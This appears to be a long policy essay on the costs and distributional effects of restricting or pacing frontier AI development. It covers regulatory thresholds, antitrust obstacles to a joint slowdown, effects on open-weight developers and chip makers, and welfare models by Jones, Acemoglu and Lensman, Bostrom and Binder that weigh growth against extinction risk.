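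A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites studied had 15 per cent fewer ties with vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 per cent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. Among advertising vendors, ties fell by 24 per cent and concentration rose by 25 per cent.

By the end of 2018 the overall effects had disappeared, although advertising was still 6 per cent more concentrated than before. Small vendors may recover once they have adapted, or websites may have stopped taking the law seriously because regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. An AI law with stronger enforcement might have a more lasting effect.

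The results on new apps do not transfer well to frontier AI. An app can cost very little to make, so even modest legal fees matter. A frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which counts only five to ten American firms that build such systems. An extra $20 million a year would deter few companies that can afford that, but it could well deter a start-up that adapts existing models for schools or law firms, if the rule covered such work.

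Websites' preference for big vendors is a better guide to what might happen in the AI market. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have trusted big vendors to offer better products or comply with the law. A hospital unsure of its liability might buy AI from a company with a large legal department for similar reasons. But the GDPR did not stop companies from building better products, so its effects are not evidence of how much a cap on development would protect the leading AI companies.

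### Laws that apply only to large developers

Legislators can avoid much of the burden on small firms by exempting them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 also uses a $500 million threshold. In the earlier example, this threshold would exempt the developer with revenue of $100 million, which would otherwise spend 20 per cent of its revenue on compliance. A company just above the threshold would spend 4 per cent. Amodei's proposed federal law would also apply only to frontier developers.

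A size threshold works less well for preventing catastrophe than for sharing costs fairly. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment but little revenue could train a very dangerous model and stay below a revenue threshold. A threshold in FLOP would cover that start-up today, but might miss a similar one once training became more efficient. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an earlier California bill tried to solve this by also covering smaller models expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, partly because it ignored small models that might be just as dangerous. A ban on superintelligence could hardly exempt small companies, so it would need another way to limit their costs, such as free government testing.

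Exempting small firms also does not prevent regulatory capture, in which large firms shape the rules in their own favour. Howard argued in 2023 that licensing would let a board decide who may build the most powerful technology, and that companies already in the market would benefit because newcomers would need the board's permission to catch up. He noted that many of the people who wrote the proposal he was criticizing had connections to OpenAI or Google.

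OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for regulating frontier AI in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan described preemption, under which federal law overrides state laws, in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors the system would depend on. If preemption took effect years before the thresholds, a company would face less regulation than before. Anthropic's plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, would require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

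Companies that write such plans do not always expect to profit from them. Mandatory tests would bind Anthropic before almost any other company, and smaller developers would be exempt until they reached the frontier. A more specific worry is the choice of evaluator. The American Conservative complains that METR, one of the evaluators Amodei favours, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and a shared connection to a funder is weak evidence of bias. The payment to Accenture looks like a bigger conflict of interest, because the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. A law could reduce this conflict by having the government appoint evaluators and charge developers for them.

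### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal *per se*, without asking whether they caused harm. Courts judge other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If a court saw a joint slowdown simply as a restriction of output, the law firm thinks a safety argument would probably not make it legal.

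Safety might not count for much under the rule of reason either. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument. An antitrust expert quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision may prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his view that preventing a catastrophe increases output and so helps competition. To accept this, a court would have to believe that the risk of catastrophe is real, which is the most disputed point.

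Holland & Knight says companies would be safer if they researched safety together but set their own timetables. That would not solve the problem described by the race models, since each company would still be free to speed up.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies used that essay and their leaders' public replies the same day, for the most part, to agree to slow down, and that this made paid subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers would presumably have to show that these statements were an agreement and not just shared opinions. Anthropic and Google both released stronger models that autumn, which will make the case harder to prove.

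### Exemptions and guidance

Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said the companies could begin without one. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, saw no need for new laws to deal with dangerous products, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies fear a waiver would strengthen the largest ones.

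Officials who say existing law already allows cooperation on safety mostly mean something more limited than a joint slowdown. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any company with concerns and mentioned a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks. That policy covers technical warnings and defences. According to Mondaq, it does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development, capabilities or release dates, which a joint slowdown would need.

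Three alternatives to a broad exemption have come up:

- **General guidance.** Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce article oppose an exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the agencies. The government withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and is considering new ones.
- **A review letter.** A company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, note that the department relaunched these letters in July 2026 and in August withdrew one it had issued in 1987. A letter also does not stop customers from suing.
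- **A safe harbour.** AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports a proposal to protect research partnerships whose members have less than 25 per cent of the market. This would help small developers, but the leading companies together would almost certainly exceed the limit.

Cooperation on safety can also make products less safe. Clubic reports that European carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust fumes, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. If AI developers agreed on a common standard, they might also agree not to exceed it. A waiver would therefore need to leave any company free to take more precautions than its competitors.

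Most of these problems disappear if the government sets the pace. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and American courts protect their right to lobby for one. Antitrust is therefore a much stronger objection to voluntary pacing than to a statutory ban, although a statute again raises the risk of regulatory capture.

### Open-weight developers and suppliers

Open-weight developers could not comply with some rules. Closed companies run their models on their own servers, so they can watch for misuse and cut off customers. A developer that releases a model for download can do neither, and users can remove the model's safeguards. A rule requiring every developer to prevent misuse might therefore amount to a ban on open release. Such a ban would remove some of the closed companies' cheapest competitors, though people would keep the models they had already downloaded.

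A rule that slows only frontier development could benefit open-weight developers. They are a few months behind and could keep working until they reached the rule's threshold, by which time their free models would be nearly as good as the ones closed companies sell. They might lose, however, from a rule that required a strict licence to release a model.

Chip makers have already lost sales to export controls, and a ban on AI development could cut their sales by a much larger percentage than it cuts total computing use. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, uses half for development and half for customers, and expects customers to need 80,000 next year. It would normally buy 60,000 more to keep the same split. If a law stops development, it can serve all its customers with the chips it already has, so it buys none. Its orders would recover once customers needed more than 100,000. Pacing development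 would hurt chip makers less, especially if cheaper computing attracted more customers.

Cloud providers lose rental income when developers train fewer models. Some also own stakes in those developers, so they would also lose money if a restriction lowered the value of AI companies. According to AI Central, Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI and receives a share of its revenue until 2030, while Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

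But the draft treaty could also bring cloud providers new customers, because many companies with small clusters would have to move them to monitored sites or rent computing instead. The big providers would pay some of the cost of inspections, but their smaller competitors might have to close or relocate.

### Where the lost revenue would go

When one American company limits its own AI development, its customers can switch to another with similar models and prices, so its competitors probably gain much of the business it loses. A law that binds every American developer leaves customers with fewer alternatives. They could keep using older American models, switch to foreign or open-weight ones, or do without.

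Even if customers switched to Chinese models, Chinese companies might not earn much. Suppose a slowdown costs American developers $10 billion in sales and 40 per cent of the lost work moves to Chinese models. If the Chinese models cost the same as the American ones, Chinese companies gain $4 billion. If they cost a thirtieth as much, which is at the extreme end of the price differences reported in 2026, Chinese companies gain about $133 million. Lower prices might attract more use, and Chinese companies would also gain users and influence, but $133 million would not pay for much frontier research.

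ChinaTalk also expects American companies to lose revenue, and argues that this revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese companies. This seems right, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. The GDPR is a partial comparison. Google and Facebook gained market share under it, but websites were using fewer vendors overall, so a larger share did not necessarily mean more business.

The delays of 2026 could provide better evidence. Anthropic was holding back its Mythos-class models between April and June, and business customers' spending in those months would show whether they bought a competitor's model, stayed with an older version of Claude or waited. No analysis of this spending seems to be public.

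## Which countries, workers and generations bear the cost of delay

A restriction would take little revenue from a country without leading AI companies, but it would still affect what AI its people can use and whether the country could ever build its own. Within each country, a delay would also hurt some people more than others. It might let an accountant keep her job but make a patient wait longer for a cure.

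### Countries that are behind

If governments froze AI capabilities, they would also freeze the ranking of countries. Whether this hurts a country that is behind depends on whether it was catching up. Suppose the leading country's AI scores 100 and gains 20 points a year. A country that scores 60 and gains 30 a year would draw level in four years, so a freeze would stop it from catching up. If it gains only 10 a year, the gap would double to 80 points in that time, so a freeze would keep it closer to the leader. Most countries are probably falling behind, because more than four-fifths of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and China.

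A country can improve its position relative to the leader and still be worse off. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) cites a forecast that AI and other automation will add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points a year to American growth until 2040. If growth would otherwise be 2 per cent, a country that gave up all of this extra growth for ten years would end up 6 to 29 per cent poorer. A ban on frontier development should cost less, since existing AI and ordinary automation account for part of the forecast.

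On the other hand, a global catastrophe would also hit countries that earn nothing from AI and have no say in how companies build it. These countries have a strong reason to support a restriction if they expect few of AI's benefits, and a weaker one if they expect cheap access to them.

### Restraint in exchange for access

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is one model for compensating countries that agree to stay behind. Most of its members gave up the right to nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. India refused to join, partly because it objected to letting those five keep their weapons. Many members complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise.

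An AI agreement could offer its members access to the strongest existing models at a fixed price, access to chips in monitored data centres for permitted work and, as under the Montreal Protocol, money for poorer countries. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is fairer than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in one way, because the United States and China would have to obey the same training limits as everyone else, whereas the nuclear powers were allowed to go on building weapons. But the two countries would keep the larger models they already have, and would at first control the treaty's council.

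Giving countries access can also undermine a restriction. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. With AI, a customer could use a model's outputs to train a model of its own, a technique called distillation. Suppliers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers, but then they can also cut off access. A country that had given up building its own AI would want a guarantee that it would not lose access in a diplomatic quarrel.

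The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took nearly the opposite approach. It would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) notes that it also covered the weights of some closed models. According to Mondaq's *Reversal of Certain Artificial Intelligence Export Control Rules*, the rule placed few restrictions on the closest allies, moderate ones on a middle tier of countries and significant ones on a third tier. A country in the middle tier could generally import about 50,000 H100s over three years, or twice as many if its government signed a security agreement with Washington.

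That was a kind of bargain, but the United States set the terms alone, and American companies could go on developing AI as fast as they liked. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, the restrictions were meant to keep American adversaries from developing advanced models, and critics thought them too broad. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, and the European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

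The Trump administration also complained that the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed diplomacy, according to A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded*. The administration dropped the rule before enforcing it, so nobody found out whether countries in the middle tier would have accepted the terms or looked for Chinese suppliers.

Governments elsewhere have mostly talked about access. In Paris in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governing AI includes ensuring access for all, especially in the global South. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China and co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Neither statement is for or against freezing AI, so they are better evidence of what poorer countries would ask for than of whether they would sign an agreement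 to freeze it.

### Workers and customers

A ban on developing AI would protect fewer jobs than it might seem to, because employers could keep adopting existing models, whose use could still grow a lot. It would delay job losses for workers whose jobs only a stronger model could do, but would give little protection to a call-centre worker whose job today's models can do.

How much a worker gains from delay depends on age. Suppose a model that can replace accountants would arrive in two years, and a ban delays it by five. A 60-year-old accountant who plans to retire at 65 would have lost her job at 62, but now keeps it until she retires. A 30-year-old colleague loses his job at 37 instead of 32. He gains five years of salary, but he still has to change careers, and he has spent those years on a skill that is about to lose its value.

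The evidence on how a halt to AI development would affect jobs is very thin. No country has tried one, so nobody can compare employment with and without a halt. Studies of current AI's effect on jobs look at what happens when firms adopt it, which a ban on development would not prevent. A halt could also lead to job losses. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists a recession among the ways a pause could backfire, though he does not estimate how likely that is. A government that mainly wanted to protect workers could make layoffs harder or pay for retraining without restricting AI development.

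If AI development slowed, customers would keep the AI they have but miss the improvements. The people who lose most are probably those who cannot afford to hire a tutor or a lawyer while they wait for better AI. But slowing development could make existing services cheaper for a while if companies had to reserve most of their compute for customers, as one of the rules Gan compares would require.

The cost of delay is harder to assess for medicines. Under the draft treaty, research on applications such as drug discovery stays legal, so patients would wait only for treatments that need more capable general AI. Bostrom points out that new treatments must also pass long clinical trials. Suppose better AI could cut the time to discover a drug from four years to one, while trials still took eight. The drug would reach patients after nine years instead of 12. If a restriction delayed the AI by two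 years, the drug would arrive after 11 years, too late for a patient with ten years to live.

Rules can also discourage medical research that they do not forbid. Joshua Gans (2024) cites a study that found patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it became possible that product liability would be extended. If researchers were unsure which AI methods were legal, an exemption for medicine might not fully protect their work.

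### Jones's rule

The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), which first appeared as a working paper in 2023, he assumes that AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but carries a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption per person has risen from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δ*T*). If *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing a person gets from consuming *c*, and death counts as zero, expected welfare is proportional to

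e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)).

Running the AI for slightly longer raises consumption by a fraction *g*. This is worth *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. The risk of losing everything costs δ × *u*(*c*). Society should therefore continue until the two are equal, which happens when

*u*(*c*) / [*c* × *u*′(*c*)] = *g*/δ.

Society should stop developing AI when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the ratio of the growth AI brings to the risk it creates. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption. That value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. If growth is 10 per cent and the risk is 1 per cent a year, society should stop when a year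 of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. With present consumption set at 1, Jones's figures are:

| γ | Value of a year of life | Consumption when AI should stop | Years of AI growth | Total risk of extinction |
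|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + ln *c* | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7*c* − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5*c*² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

In the logarithmic case, a society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and cannot exceed 7. Even unlimited wealth would make people only a sixth better off, so society should stop after four and a half years. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the right side of the equation falls to 5, below today's value of 6, and society should not start at all, whichever row applies.

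Under this rule, poorer people should accept more risk. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption. At a yearly extinction risk of 2 per cent, which an average American should refuse, this person should want AI growth to continue for about 5.4 years, even though the total risk over that period is 10 per cent. But if only half the growth reached poor people, the right side of the rule would fall to 2.5, no higher than the value this person places on a year of life, and they should also want to stop immediately. So whether poor countries should want fast AI development depends heavily on whether they share in the benefits.

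Longer lives change the result more than wealth does, because added years of life keep their value while each addition to consumption is worth less than the last. In a second model, the risk of extinction comes all at once, when society adopts AI. With γ at 2, society should accept a risk of at most 4.9 per cent in exchange for 10 per cent growth, and only 7.1 per cent for infinite consumption. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit for 10 per cent growth would rise to 29 per cent.

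Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", and his conclusions change completely when the risk rises from 1 to 2 per cent. He also leaves out safety research, which could make it worth waiting until AI is less dangerous. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include such pauses. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in his code and found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

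A more basic objection is that the first model's result does not depend on how many future people there are or how much weight society gives them, because each of them shares in both the growth and the risk. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people disagree, and that their view would justify more caution.

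### Waiting to see whether AI is safe

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that waiting might let society learn whether the technology is dangerous, a reason for delay that Jones leaves out. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to go back. Schools, for instance, might find that chatbots harm learning but be unable to get rid of them.

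In their example, the chance that a disaster is coming at all is 20 per cent. If one is coming, it has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any year. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the chance that one is coming, to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. If a disaster happens, half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it, and the yearly damage in each is one to five times the sector's output. Society should adopt the technology in the least dangerous sectors first and add the others as it becomes more confident that no disaster is coming.

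Acemoglu and Lensman report that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Solving their equations for particular sectors gives these dates:

| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Least dangerous sector should adopt | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half of all sectors should have adopted | Year 35 | Year 48 |
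| Most dangerous sector should adopt | Year 43 | Year 59 |

A person aged 60 at the start would be 78 before any sector used the slower-growing technology, and would probably not live to see it used in half of them. Most of the benefit goes to people who are now children or not yet born.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society should take longer to adopt a better technology fully, mainly because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, and the damage keeps growing. This result depends heavily on how much the future counts. They discount it at 4 per cent a year, barely more than the faster growth rate. If a sector is stuck with damage that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology, the total discounted loss is about 71 at the slower growth rate and 500 at the faster one. But if the damage is smaller than what a sector produces with the new technology,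 faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

The bigger limitation for judging a ban on development is that the model covers only the use of AI. In the model, the technology keeps improving and society keeps learning about its dangers even while nobody uses it. A ban on development would stop the improvement and might stop much of the learning. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use could teach people how to use a technology safely, which would favour trying it in a few sectors first. They also say that preventing misuse directly could make faster adoption the better choice.

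Their case for regulation is less sensitive to these numbers. Companies bear only part of the damage from a disaster, so they adopt AI too early. A tax on each sector equal to the expected harm to others would correct this, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of that harm. A simpler policy is to keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Customers of those sectors would wait for the benefits, while everyone else could benefit immediately.

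### Why the old and the ill may favour speed

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure ageing as well as most diseases. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. If people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if nobody aged past 20, launching superintelligence now increases life expectancy whenever

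(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If it would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33 per cent.

The choice is usually between launching now and launching later, when safety research has reduced the risk. Suppose the risk is *p* at first and falls at a rate *r*, while people die at a yearly rate *m* before the launch and *n* after a successful one. In Bostrom's model the best delay in years is

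(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)],

or zero if this is negative. With *m* at 1/40 and *n* at 1/1,400, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
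| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A short delay is best when safety research is fast, because most of the work is soon done, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom thinks safety research would go fastest once developers had the finished system to test. He therefore suggests building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use.

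Age groups have conflicting interests in delay that are not visible in the averages. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 60 years left should want to wait 12.7 years, and someone with ten years left only about four months. Seriously ill people of any age should also want a short wait. Bostrom adds that people with poor lives have less to lose and more to gain, so a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should probably move faster.

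One could object that people over 70 have already had full lives and should not put the young at risk. Bostrom answers that extra years seem worth little today mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up no more than one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

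The results depend on an enormous reward, and the model assumes that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence succeeds. If treatments took ten years to reach everyone, a person with a life expectancy of ten years would have a 37 per cent chance of living to receive them. The results also depend on how much people discount the future. With a 50 per cent initial risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, Bostrom finds no reason to wait, but if people discount the future at 3 per cent a year, the best delay is 29 years.

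A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that it leaves out almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the paper's view of ethics as the whole truth, but thinks it worth working out as part of a more complete view. Olle Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. His example suggests that people do not always want what a calculation based on their remaining years would favour.

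### People who are not yet born

Bostrom's model counts human extinction only as the death of everyone now alive. Anyone who also cares about future generations has much more to lose from extinction. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that humanity as a whole might reasonably accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more.

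In Binder's model, as Bostrom describes it, humanity should delay launching AI as long as safety research reduces the risk from AI faster than other threats to humanity's survival build up. Suppose those other threats have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and the risk from AI starts at 5 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Humanity should then wait about 16 years, until the AI risk is just under 1 per cent. In Bostrom's first timing model, the best delay for people alive today is zero. At the death rate he assumes, about a third of them would die during the 16-year wait.

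Future generations could also lose if a delay never ended. Bostrom notes that the people who decide when to launch may never be very old or very ill, so they would prefer to wait. By the time they are old, younger people with the same preference may have replaced them. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement, but an international body with sole control over the timing would have no competitors.
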